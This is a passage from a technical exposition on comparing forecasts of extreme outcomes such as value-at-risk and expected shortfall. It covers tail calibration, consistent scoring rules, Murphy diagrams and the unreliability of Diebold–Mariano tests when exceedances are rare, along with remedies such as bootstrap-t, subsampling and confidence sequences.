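for each outcome Y above t. This is the probability that the forecast gave to a smaller excess, once t had been exceeded. If the forecasts are right, Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Allen and colleagues combine the two requirements in one definition. Forecasts are probabilistically tail calibrated if, for every u between 0 and 1,

P(Z ≤ u and Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → u

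as t approaches the largest possible outcome. Although Z uses only extreme outcomes, exaggeration does not pay, because the frequency ratio counts every forecast.

The alarmist and stretched forecasts fail in different ways at t = 90. Over 1,000 days, the alarmist's probabilities of a loss above 90 add up to 500, but only about 100 such losses occur, so the ratio is 0.2. The stretched forecast has a ratio of about 1, but every value of Z is below 0.011, because it gives probability to excesses of up to 910 and no actual excess is larger than 10.

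Forecasts can look calibrated overall and still fail in the tail. In an example adapted from Allen and colleagues, a forecaster of a loss distributed uniformly between 0 and 100 tosses a coin each day. She reports an even mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted down by 100 on heads or up by 100 on tails. She passes the standard check, that her forecast distribution function F evaluated at the actual loss Y is uniform over all days, because her errors on heads and tails cancel out. But her forecast probability of a loss above 90 averages 0.3, three times the true value.

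Allen and colleagues found a similar failure in real forecasts of daily rainfall at 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018. They corrected the output of a physics-based model in two ways, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. Both versions were well calibrated overall, and the logistic one had a CRPS about 1% better. But its tail was much too light, so someone choosing by the CRPS alone would have picked the forecasts that understate heavy rain. The generalised extreme value version was close to calibrated at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, although statistical tests still showed some discrepancy in the size of the excesses at 5 and 10 mm and in their frequency at 15 mm.

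A forecaster who always reports the long-run distribution of rainfall passes the check for tail calibration, and so does one who correctly distinguishes stormy days from dry ones. To tell them apart, Allen and colleagues group the days by information available in advance and repeat the check within each group. The first forecaster then fails because she understates the risk on stormy days and overstates it on dry ones. If two forecasters both fail, or if each passes only when the days are grouped by a different kind of information, the check does not show which is better.

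## When do two valid scores rank the same forecasters differently?

Every strictly consistent score for a functional gives the true value the best expected score, but two such scores can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently. Suppose a loss is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, so its 90% quantile is 90. Forecaster A always reports 81, and forecaster B always reports 99.5. For two quantile scores, the excess formula from earlier gives how much worse each forecaster's expected score is than the expected score from reporting 90.

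| Score | A (81) | B (99.5) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, g(u) = u | 0.405 | 0.451 | A |
| Logarithmic, g(u) = log u | 0.00482 | 0.00469 | B |

B is further from 90, so the pinball score favours A. The logarithmic score weights an error at level u by 1/u. A's error runs from 81 to 90 and B's from 90 to 99.5, so A's gets more weight, and this score favours B. Because these are expected scores, a longer record would not settle the disagreement.

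### When all scores agree

Suppose one forecaster reports the correct value given everything she knows, and her rival knows nothing that she doesn't. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that she then has the better expected score under every strictly consistent score, whether or not her rival's forecast is correct given what he knows, unless the two always make the same forecast. Given what she knows on a particular day, her rival's report is a fixed number, and no number has a lower expected score than the correct value. Averaging over days preserves this advantage.

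For example, suppose a signal shows each morning whether the uniform loss will fall in the lower or upper half of its range. A forecaster who sees the signal reports a 90% quantile of 45 for the lower half and 95 for the upper half, while one who doesn't see it always reports 90. Losses exceed each forecaster's report on one day in ten, but the first has an expected pinball score of 2.25 and the second 4.5. Every other strictly consistent score also favours the first. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) applies the same reasoning to forecasts of expected shortfall (ES).

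Real forecasters rarely meet these conditions. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that rankings can depend on the score if models are wrong, if forecasters have to estimate their parameters, or if each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. In one simulation, a persistent series resembling inflation depends on its last five values. One forecaster repeats the latest value, which is a slightly wrong model. Another fits the correct model to 100 past observations, which introduces estimation error. Squared error ranks the first forecaster higher, but scores for the mean with φ(x) = |x|ᵏ rank the second higher when k is above about 3.5.

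Two valid scores can rank forecasters differently even when the forecasters differ only in their information. In another of Patton's examples, restated here for losses, one shock raises or lowers the loss by 1 with equal probability, and another adds 5 on 5% of days. Each forecaster sees a different shock and correctly reports the mean loss given that shock. Scores that emphasise high values rank the forecaster who sees the rare shock higher, while scores with enough weight on low values reverse the ranking.

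Such reversals may be less common far out in the tail. Patton also compared a forecaster who tracks the average return but assumes constant volatility with one who tracks volatility but assumes a constant average return. At the 5% quantile of returns, which corresponds to value-at-risk (VaR) with τ = 0.05, the volatility forecaster did better under every score in the family Patton tried. At the 25% quantile, the ranking depended on the score. Volatility matters more in the tail, so the volatility forecaster had a larger advantage there.

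### Order-sensitivity

The ranking of A and B can depend on the score only because the two forecasts are on opposite sides of the true quantile. When two forecasts are on the same side, order-sensitivity guarantees that the nearer one ranks higher under every consistent score.

This order-sensitivity does not depend on the formula for quantile scores. Let F be the true distribution, z the more distant report and x the nearer one. Choose a distribution G for which z is correct. As we gradually mix G into F, the functional passes through every value between the truth and z, so x is correct for some mixture. Under that mixture, x scores better than z, but under G it scores worse. The mixture's expected scores are averages of those under F and G, so x must score better than z under F.

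Expected squared error is always lower for the forecast closer to the true mean, even when the two forecasts are on opposite sides of it. Fissler and Ziegel show that squared error is essentially the only score for the mean with this property. They also prove that, for a broad class of distributions, no sufficiently smooth quantile score has the equivalent property.

For a pair such as (VaR, ES), the meaning of "nearer" is less clear. As we saw earlier, improving one component can worsen the joint score. But Fissler and Ziegel prove a weaker result for vectors that change continuously as we mix distributions. If every allowed report is correct for some distribution, a continuous path leads from any wrong report to the correct one, and the expected score never rises along it. The path may be curved, but for FZ0 a straight line works whenever the true ES is positive. For example, moving halfway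 from (80, 100) to the correct (90, 95) lowers the expected FZ0 score from 4.605 to 4.567.

### Elementary scores and the decisions behind them

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, showed that every consistent quantile score is a mixture of very simple ones. For a threshold θ, the elementary score is

- τ if y ≤ θ < x, a false alarm,
- 1 − τ if x ≤ θ < y, a miss,
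- 0 if the forecast x and the outcome y are on the same side of θ.

In the general quantile score, the factor g(x) − g(y) is the amount by which g rises between y and x. Adding up the rises over all thresholds in between gives

S(x, y) = ∫ S_θ(x, y) dg(θ).

The pinball score gives every threshold the same weight, while the logarithmic score gives θ a weight of 1/θ.

Each elementary score corresponds to a decision. Ehm and colleagues describe a bet that the outcome will exceed θ. With τ = 0.1, the stake is 1 and a winning bet pays 10. A town faces the same choice if a temporary flood barrier costs 1 and prevents damage of 10 whenever the water rises above θ. It should put up the barrier if the probability of such a flood is above 0.1, that is, if the 90% quantile is above θ. Compared with a town that knew the outcome in advance, it loses 1 if it puts up a barrier it didn't need and 9 if it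 doesn't put up one it needed. These losses are ten times the elementary scores.

For an expectile at level a, the elementary penalty also depends on how far the outcome y is from the threshold θ. It is (1 − a)|y − θ| for a false alarm and a|y − θ| for a miss. Ehm and colleagues imagine an investor who can pay θ for a future revenue y, with profits taxed at one rate and losses deductible at another. The two rates determine the expectile level, and she should invest if her forecast of that expectile exceeds θ. If the tax on profits is 50% and losses are not deductible, the level is 1/3. A level of 0.9 would require, for example, untaxed profits and an 89% tax rebate on losses, so this interpretation suits tail expectiles less well.

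### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. A forecaster whose curve is never above another's is at least as good under every consistent score, because all of these scores are mixtures of the elementary ones. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which consistent score is used.

The curves for A and B cross at 90. They differ only between 81 and 99.5, as these expected scores illustrate.

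| Threshold θ | Truth (90) | A (81) | B (99.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 85 | 0.085 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| 95 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.095 |

A town that floods at 85 should therefore prefer B, and one that floods at 95 should prefer A. The area between the truth's curve and A's curve is 0.405, and the area between the truth's curve and B's is 0.451. These areas are the pinball excesses from the first table.

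With real data, the curve for a quantile forecast is flat except for jumps at the forecasts and outcomes, so we need to check only those values. Ehm and colleagues compared two methods for predicting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest, using 5,136 forecasts of the 90% quantile. Both methods came close to the required coverage, with outcomes below the forecasts about 90% of the time, but one method's forecasts averaged 9.2 metres per second and the other's 9.7. The method with the lower forecasts scored better in the Murphy diagram.

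Often neither forecaster dominates the other. Ehm and colleagues compared ten artificial forecasters modelled on participants in a world-events survey, who gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. The curves also crossed for two surveys of US inflation. Professional forecasters did better at low thresholds and consumers at high ones, perhaps because consumers' forecasts were closer to the high inflation before 1992. But the 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold.

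### Murphy diagrams for VaR and ES

Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, extended the method to (VaR, ES). Let q and e be the reported VaR and ES, and let B(q, y) = q + (y − q)₊/τ, as in the construction of the joint score. For losses, their elementary score at threshold v is

S_v(q, e, y) = 1{e ≤ v}(B(q, y) − v) + (v − y)₊.

Ziegel and colleagues relate this to selling a put option, which protects its buyer against a fall in an asset's price. The equivalent for losses is an insurer that covers the part of a loss above a deductible q for a premium of τ(v − q). Its profit is τ(v − B(q, y)). The best deductible is the VaR, which gives an expected profit of τ(v − ES), so the insurer should sell only if ES is below v. For the uniform loss with v = 97 and a deductible of 90, the premium is 0.7 and the expected payout is 0.5.

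An FZ score without a separate quantile part mixes these elementary scores with weight −ψ″(v), which is 1/v² for FZ0. Ziegel and colleagues recommend this subclass because it emphasises ES as much as possible. Two scores in the subclass can still rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. The table gives the expected excess of two reports for the uniform loss.

| Choice of ψ(e) | Report (90, 110) | Report (85, 95) | Better |
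|---|---|---|---|
| log e (FZ0) | 0.0102 | 0.0132 | (90, 110) |
| −1/e | 0.000196 | 0.000139 | (85, 95) |

The first report overstates ES, which worsens its score only at thresholds between 95 and 110, while the second has the wrong VaR, which worsens its score at every threshold above 95. The function −1/e puts relatively little weight on high thresholds, so it penalises the second report less. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) provides similar diagrams for range value-at-risk and its two quantiles.

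### Testing for dominance

A difference between two Murphy curves may be due to chance, and testing many thresholds separately produces false alarms. Ziegel and colleagues therefore test each threshold and adjust for the number of tests by randomly swapping the two forecasters' labels each day. This shows how large the biggest difference would typically be if the forecasters were equally good.

They applied the test to ten years of daily S&P 500 and DAX returns at the 97.5% level. The results favoured a model that uses price movements within each day over historical simulation, which takes VaR and ES directly from past returns. For both indices, the test rejected the hypothesis that historical simulation dominated the intraday model, but not the reverse hypothesis. The intraday model also did better than a standard volatility model on the S&P 500, but on the DAX the test rejected neither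 hypothesis and so did not separate the two models. Failing to reject dominance does not prove it, since the record may be too short to detect a violation.

*Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) develops tests of whether one quantile or expectile forecast is better than another under all consistent scores. Barendse and Patton (2022), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, use the largest test statistic over a continuous range of scores. They find its critical value by resampling blocks of consecutive days, which preserves short-term dependence. In their simulations, a standard Wald test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them up to 50% of the time. Bonferroni corrections avoided this problem but often missed real differences.

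### Choosing a score in advance

When neither forecaster dominates, someone who needs a winner has to choose a score. Fissler and Ziegel advise choosing it before seeing the data, so that nobody can pick the score that gives the ranking they want. Patton adds that forecasters need to know which score will be used, because the best way to fit an imperfect model depends on it. For example, if the true relationship is curved and the model is a straight line, different scores for the mean lead to different lines, each fitting best where its score puts the most weight.

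If the user's costs are known, they should determine the score. A town with a single flood threshold needs only one elementary score, while an agency serving many towns can weight each threshold by the number of towns that use it. Ehm and colleagues recommend Murphy diagrams when costs are unknown or confidential, or when many users rely on the same forecasts.

Without known costs, we might require that changing the units of measurement never changes the ranking. Both the pinball and logarithmic scores meet this requirement, so it doesn't determine whether A or B ranks higher. Adding a constant to every loss and forecast, however, can change the logarithmic ranking but not the pinball ranking. For example, if a bank added a fixed cost of 1,000 to every loss and forecast, the logarithmic score would favor A instead of B. The pinball score is therefore the better choice if the zero point is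 arbitrary, and the logarithmic score is better if proportional errors matter.

Heavy tails limit the choice further, because some scores require more finite moments than others. The tests in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) assume that the average of |Y|ᵖ is finite for some p above 2 with the pinball score, and for some p above 8 with squared error. A loss with an extreme value index of 0.25 can meet the first condition but not the second.

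### What a ranking hides

Even an undisputed ranking does not show why one forecaster did better. Dimitriadis and Puke split the average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Regressing the outcomes on the forecasts, with the same score as the loss function, gives recalibrated forecasts. Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration improves the score. Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, and discrimination is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts improve on it. Miscalibration and discrimination cannot be negative in the sample, because the regression can reproduce both the original forecasts and the best constant.

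To apply this to the forecasters with and without the morning signal, suppose a third forecaster sees the signal but always reports a number 10 too low, either 35 or 85.

| Reported quantile | Pinball score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Losses above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 4.50 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 45 or 95 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 10% |
| 35 or 85 | 3.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 30% |

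Uncertainty is 4.5 for all three. The third forecaster fails a check of how often losses exceed her forecasts, but she still scores better than the one who always says 90. Adding 10 to each of her forecasts would fully correct them, while the constant forecaster needs more information to improve.

Dimitriadis and Puke found the same pattern in 99% VaR forecasts for S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022.

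| Model | Pinball score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Calibration p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intraday data | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| Standard volatility model | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

Historical simulation had the worst score of the three models but was the only one to pass the calibration test, which the best-scoring model failed most clearly. Historical simulation reacts slowly to new crises, so it distinguishes poorly between calm and dangerous days. Someone who relied on the calibration test alone would still keep it and reject the two better-scoring models.

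Testing the parts separately can reveal differences that don't show up in the total score, although the size of each part depends on the score used, and a linear regression can miss some kinds of miscalibration. Dimitriadis and Puke compared the same two inflation surveys as Ehm and colleagues. They found that the surveys were similarly calibrated but that the professionals' forecasts had significantly better discrimination, even though the overall difference in scores was typically not significant.

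## How many extreme outcomes does a fair comparison need?

A gap between two forecasters' average scores may be due to chance. The usual way to check is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Let d be forecaster A's score minus forecaster B's on one day. The test divides the average of d over T days by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / (s/√T),

where s² estimates the variance of d, with an adjustment if successive days are correlated. If the two expected scores are equal, the central limit theorem makes DM approximately standard normal for large T. A 5% test therefore declares a winner when DM is below −1.96 or above 1.96, and each forecaster should win by luck 2.5% of the time.

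The theorem requires a finite variance, and the approximation is good only if many days contribute to the average and no small group of days dominates it. Comparisons of tail forecasts can violate both conditions.

### Exceedances as the sample size

Take the uniform loss with τ = 0.1, and suppose A reports a quantile of 80 while B reports the correct 90. The difference between their pinball scores is

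- −1 if the loss is at most 80,
- between −1 and 9 if the loss is between 80 and 90,
- 9 if the loss is above 90.

A loss of 10 and a loss of 70 give the same difference, because we know before the day begins that A will gain 1 unless the loss exceeds 80. In general, if A's quantile is lower than B's by H, the difference is −τH on every quiet day, when the loss doesn't exceed A's quantile, and at most (1 − τ)H on other days. Interval scores have the same structure, and so does FZ0, as we saw earlier. Coelho therefore concludes that the effective sample size is the number of exceedances.

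The table applies this to the uniform loss. At each τ, B is correct and A reports a level that losses exceed twice as often as they should. The third column gives the number of days needed for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting B's advantage, if we treat the average difference as normal with a known variance.

| τ | Reports of A and B | Days needed | Expected losses above A's report |
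|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 and 90 | 348 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 98 and 99 | 4,115 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 99.8 and 99.9 | 41,790 | 84 |

The number of days needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ, while the number of exceedances hardly changes. At 250 trading days a year, the number of days in the last row amounts to 167 years.

### A minimum for every test

A better test cannot avoid this growth. Coelho proves this using a loss with only two possible values. Again let A's quantile be lower than B's by H. With probability θ the loss equals B's report and so exceeds A's; otherwise it lies below both. The score difference is (1 − τ)H in the first case and −τH in the second, so its expected value is H(θ − τ). If θ = τ, the forecasters tie, and if θ = 2τ, B is better. To tell these cases apart, a test must distinguish an exceedance probability of τ from one of 2τ.

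The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how well any test can do this. It states that the two error probabilities of a test based on T observations add up to at least ½exp(−TK), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For exceedance probabilities of 2% and 1%,

K = 0.02 log(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 log(0.98/0.99) = 0.00391.

If both error probabilities are at most 5%, their sum is at most 0.1, so TK must be at least log 5 = 1.609. This requires at least about 411 observations. For probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1%, K is 0.000387, and at least about 4,160 observations are needed. In both cases, the expected number of exceedances is only about four at the lower probability and eight at the higher one.

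The inequality also holds with the two distributions exchanged, which changes K and raises these minimums to 516 and 5,236. The best test here, which counts exceedances, needs still more observations to keep both error rates at 5%, roughly 1,600 in the first case and 16,000 in the second.

Coelho's general bound for two fixed quantile forecasts is

T ≥ τ(1 − τ)(H/Δ)² log(1/(4δ)),

where Δ is the expected score difference to be detected, at most τH, and δ is the largest error probability allowed. Halving Δ quadruples the minimum. The bound covers some pairs of forecasts and not every pair, but the losses in its proof are bounded, so the difficulty comes from rarity and not from heavy tails.

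### Why the test favours the less cautious forecaster

When exceedances are scarce, the Diebold–Mariano test does something worse than failing to find a winner. Consider the two-valued loss again, with τ = 0.025 and a record of 250 days. If k of the losses are exceedances, the test statistic is approximately

(k − 6.25)/√k,

because the average difference depends on how far k is from 250τ = 6.25, while its standard error grows with √k. A small k makes the average favour A and also makes the standard error small, so the result looks precise. A large k favours B but inflates the standard error.

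As a result, the test declares A better if there are at most two exceedances, but declares B better only if there are at least 14. When the forecasters are equally good, it declares A better in 5.0% of records and B in 0.5%, although both rates should be 2.5%. When the exceedance probability is 3%, B is better, but the test declares A better almost as often as B (1.9% against 2.0%).

In the extreme case of no exceedances, the less cautious forecaster scores better every day, and the score differences vary only if the forecasts do. Coelho proves that, whichever forecaster is really better, the test declares this one better with at least about the probability of seeing no exceedance. If losses exceed A's report 2% of the time, the probability of 50 days without an exceedance is 36%. A test that controls its error rate cannot reject this often. The probability that it declares A better is at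 most its permitted error rate plus the probability of at least one exceedance.

Coelho measured the size of the problem by simulating pairs of interval forecasts. In each pair, one interval was 15% too narrow and the other was too wide by the amount that made their expected scores equal. The table shows how often tests at the 5% level rejected equal expected scores for 99% intervals. The last column uses the bootstrap-t method, described below.

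| Outcomes | Rounds | Expected misses of the narrower interval | DM favours narrower | DM favours wider | Bootstrap-t favours narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 250 | 7 | 12.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Normal | 4,000 | 115 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Heavy-tailed | 250 | 4 | 18.6% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Heavy-tailed | 4,000 | 63 | 5.2% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

At every interval level Coelho tried, the narrower interval falsely won more than twice as often as the nominal 2.5% whenever there were fewer than 25 expected misses. With heavy-tailed outcomes, this also happened in some cases with up to 63 expected misses. Two standard small-sample corrections changed the false-win rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. They adjust the variance estimate or the critical values but keep the test symmetric, whereas the differences are skewed, with many small gains for the narrower interval and a few large losses.

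### Wrong winners in risk models

Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, had already found that the worse forecast sometimes won in simulations of daily returns with changing volatility and heavy-tailed shocks. One forecaster used the true model, while the other had the right volatility but assumed normal shocks, which understates the 99% VaR. The table gives the share of 10,000 simulations in which the Diebold–Mariano test favored each forecaster.

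| Score | Days | True model wins | Normal model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, τ = 0.01 | 251 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Pinball, τ = 0.01 | 2,500 | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| VaR and ES jointly, τ = 0.01 | 251 | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| VaR and ES jointly, τ = 0.01 | 2,500 | 34.3% | 0.1% |

After one year, a significant result is far more likely to be wrong than right. After ten years, wrong results are rare, but the test usually finds no significant difference. Also scoring ES helps when records are long, probably because the sizes of the exceedances then matter more. At τ = 0.1, by contrast, the pinball score identifies the true model in 73% of ten-year records.

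Bauer also examined how easily a supervisor could catch a bank that deliberately misreports its 99% VaR, this time with constant volatility. With 251 days of data, the test detects a bank that overstates its risk by reporting the 99.5% quantile in 14% of simulations, but it detects one that understates its risk by reporting the 98% quantile in only 2.5%. The test detects understatement more often than overstatement only in the longest records, with rates of 52% and 45% after 2,500 days.

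The same tilt appears in real forecasts. Coelho compared six standard models of VaR and ES in pairs, using daily returns on seven stock indices from 2000 to September 2026, and scored them with FZ0 over separate 250-day windows, the length of a regulatory backtest. At the 97.5% level, the median window had nine days on which the loss exceeded at least one of the two VaR forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test found a significant difference in 18% of comparisons, and 73% of these favoured the less cautious model.

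To check these results, Coelho compared the models' average scores on all the other days. The ranking on those days contradicted 18.4% of the significant results favouring the less cautious model and 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one. At the 99% level, the shares were 21.1% and 10.5%. A contradiction does not prove an error, since one model may really have been better during a particular year. But scarce exceedances explain why contradictions are more common when the result favours the less cautious model, while real differences between years do not obviously explain it.

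### Expected shortfall can be shown too low, but not high enough

With two fixed quantile forecasts, one day can change the total score difference only by a limited amount. With two different ES forecasts there is no such limit. Suppose A reports (90, 95) for the uniform loss and B reports (90, 110). Beyond 90, each extra unit of loss raises A's FZ0 score relative to B's by

(1/0.1)(1/95 − 1/110) = 0.0144.

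A huge loss counts heavily against the forecaster who reported the lower ES. This is true of every strictly consistent score in the Fissler–Ziegel class, because the weight on the excess loss, ψ′(e)/τ, is larger when the reported ES is lower.

A is correct here and has the better expected score, by 0.0102. Now suppose that a loss of 7,300 also occurs one day in ten thousand. The true ES rises to about 102, which gives B's forecast the better expected score. But a record of 250 days has a 97.5% chance of not containing this loss, and would then look exactly like a record of the uniform loss. For any record length, we can choose a loss rare enough that the record almost certainly doesn't contain it, and large enough to reverse the ranking.

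Coelho proves this for fixed forecasts and independent losses. Suppose a test wrongly declares the lower ES forecast better at most 5% of the time, for every loss distribution with a finite mean. Then it also declares that forecast better at most 5% of the time when it is better. The proof applies Bahadur and Savage's argument about the mean to score differences.

No such obstacle prevents us from showing that the lower ES forecast is worse. The procedure is as follows:

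1. Select the days on which A's ES forecast was lower than B's.
2. Replace any loss above a ceiling fixed in advance, such as twice the higher ES forecast, by the ceiling itself. This can only help A, because larger losses count against the lower forecast.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the average of these capped score differences, which now lie in a known range. If the limit is above zero, A was worse on those days, and the uncapped losses could only strengthen that conclusion.

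Using the full record of about 15 to 22 years for the seven stock indices, this procedure showed that the less cautious model was worse on its own days for 48% of pairs at the 97.5% level. It never showed this within a 250-day window.

A ceiling on possible losses removes the asymmetry. If everyone knows the loss cannot exceed 100, as in the uniform example, the score difference has a known range and either forecaster can win. An insurer whose contracts cap each claim may have such a ceiling, but a bank that has sold options with unlimited payouts does not. Anyone who wants to reward a lower ES forecast for being more accurate should therefore state the largest loss they assume.

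### Score differences with infinite variance

Heavy tails cause a separate problem. If the score differences have infinite variance, the central limit theorem does not apply. A few of the largest differences dominate both the average and its estimated standard error, so the ratio of the two does not become normal however many days we add.

Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, derived the distribution that this ratio approaches instead. When that distribution is skewed, as it can be, the usual limits of ±1.96 are wrong. They simulated differences with a mean of exactly zero and 90% of the extreme shocks positive. The table shows how often a 5% test wrongly found a winner for three values of γ, the extreme value index of the differences. Their variance is infinite when γ is above 0.5.

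| γ | DM, 1,000 days | DM, 100,000 days | Subsampling, 1,000 days | Subsampling, 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 0.67 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.53 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The 71% is a worst case that requires both a very heavy tail and strong skewness. When positive and negative extremes were equally likely, the Diebold–Mariano test was wrong in only 3% to 8% of cases. But skewness is typical in comparisons of tail forecasts, because the largest score differences come from exceedances and mostly count against the less cautious forecaster.

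Whether the score difference has infinite variance depends on the score as well as the losses. For two fixed quantile forecasts, the pinball difference is bounded, so its variance is finite even if the losses have no mean. The variance can become infinite if the forecasts follow volatility and volatility has a heavy tail, because the forecasts are then sometimes very far apart. For ES, the difference grows in proportion to the loss, so its variance is infinite even for fixed forecasts if the loss has an index above 0.5.

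The subsampling method in the table avoids the normal approximation. It recalculates a version of the test statistic on every block of about 1.5√n consecutive days in a record of n days, and takes the critical values from the spread of the results. Frederiksen and colleagues prove that the method's error rate approaches 5% as the record gets longer, whether or not the variance is finite.

They applied it to 95% VaR forecasts for the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar, over 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. One volatility model, fitted with a Fissler–Ziegel score, was significantly better than each of nine competitors under the Diebold–Mariano test. Under subsampling, it was no longer significantly better than the three simplest, which used historical simulation over the past 125, 250 or 500 days. Against the 500-day version, the statistic was 5.2, below the upper critical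 value of 6.3 from subsampling. The score differences for this pair had an estimated γ of about 0.67, and 86% of the extreme ones favoured the volatility model. These 26 years of data are not enough to tell whether the simple methods are equally good.

### Remedies and their costs

Four methods can replace the normal critical values.

| Method | Error control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap-t | Approximate | Can fail with very few exceedances |
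| Subsampling | In long records, even with infinite variance | Slow to become accurate when tails are very heavy and skewed |
| Confidence sequence | At every sample size | Two to three times as many observations |
| Sequential model confidence set | At every sample size, for many forecasters | Often leaves several candidates |

The bootstrap-t method draws days from the record at random with replacement and recalculates the whole test statistic for each artificial record. The results show how skewed the statistic is, so the critical values can be further from zero on one side than on the other. If the differences are correlated over time, the method draws blocks of days instead. In Coelho's simulations, it wrongly favoured the narrower interval in at most 3.6% of cases, except in the smallest sample, where the rate was 6.4%. When exceedances were plentiful, it had about the same power as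 the ordinary test.

On the stock indices, the bootstrap-t version reduced the share of significant results favouring the less cautious model from 73% to 51% at the 97.5% level. But resampling cannot add exceedances that the record lacks, and at the 99% level the other days still contradicted 14.2% of the results favouring that model, compared with 6.3% of those favouring its rival.

Bauer and Coelho tested different procedures, so Bauer's warning against bootstrapped critical values in short samples does not necessarily contradict Coelho's results. In the pairwise tests, Bauer used the bootstrap only to estimate the variance and kept the normal critical values, so these tests did not correct for the skewness.

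Subsampling also needs exceedances. With 250 days of data, its rule for block length gives 23-day blocks, and at the 97.5% level each block contains on average about 0.6 exceedances of an accurate forecast. Subsampling suits long records with heavy tails better than one-year comparisons.

A confidence sequence gives a range for the average expected score difference that we can update every day, with at most a 5% chance that it is ever wrong. We can therefore stop as soon as the range shows that A or B is better, whereas repeating an ordinary test would produce more and more false winners. We imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets each day that B will score better than A. If B is not better on average, the gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, so we can declare B better if it reaches that level. A second gambler bets on A in the same way.

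Coelho's version measures each difference from its known quiet-day value, so only exceedances add to the estimated variance. The number of days it needs therefore grows like 1/τ, the slowest growth possible. Its error rate in the simulations was at most 0.3%. At every level from 80% to 99.5%, it typically needed 126 to 237 misses to separate a correct normal interval from one that was too narrow or too wide. A simpler sequence that used only the range of the differences needed 50 to 73 times as many rounds at the 99.5% level. Another sequence, based on a large-sample approximation, produced a false winner in more than half of the simulations at the 99% level.

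The guarantee comes with lower power. Coelho compared six methods for producing intervals on seven public data sets, including electricity prices and road traffic. For 99% intervals, the Diebold–Mariano test found a difference in 54% of the 105 pairs, and the confidence sequence in only 18%. When Coelho applied both to the first half of each record, results from the second half agreed with all 15 differences the sequence had found at that level and with 90% of the 49 the test had found.

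With more than two forecasters, many analysts use a model confidence set, which repeatedly tests the remaining candidates and removes the worst until no significant difference is left. The bias of the underlying test carries over to this procedure. In one of Bauer's simulations with five models and 251 days, it eliminated the true model of the 99% VaR in 22% of cases, but eliminated a version that wrongly assumed normal shocks in only 2%.

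*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) combines the gambling approach with this kind of elimination. Its set contains all the best forecasters at every moment with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In a simulation with 49 forecasters, the set never lost the best one, but it still contained about eight on average after 1,000 rounds. The ordinary model confidence set usually left fewer candidates, but when the researchers updated it over time, it kept the best one in only about 80% of simulations instead of the intended 90%.

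They also compared six models that forecast weekly US deaths from COVID-19. By early 2024, after nearly four years, their method had eliminated three models at the median but only two at the 70% quantile. It also eliminated three at the 10% quantile, but took considerably longer than at the median. The method is easiest to apply when the limits on score differences are known in advance. Differences in quantile scores have such limits, but comparisons of expected shortfall (ES) have them only if someone supplies a ceiling on losses.

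### Pooling many series

If one series has too few exceedances, we can combine several, such as different stock indices or weather stations. How much this adds depends on whether their extremes occur together. If K series have equally variable score differences and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as having

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent series. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many series we add. With a correlation of only 0.1, 166 series are worth fewer than ten.

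For tail scores, the correlation that matters is mainly between exceedances, which can be high even if the series move separately on ordinary days. Suppose that whenever one of seven stock indices exceeds its 97.5% VaR, each of the others has a 50% chance of exceeding its own on the same day. The exceedances then have a correlation of about 0.49, and the seven indices provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Over 250 days, the indices would have about 44 exceedances in total, equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

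Treating pooled results as independent would therefore overstate the evidence. Coelho's comparison of 18.4% with 6.9% draws on 2,130 tests, but the tests share returns and market crises. Resampling whole calendar years to account for this, Coelho finds a 95% interval of 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points for the gap. If the significant results were independent, the interval would be narrower, from about 5 to 18 points.

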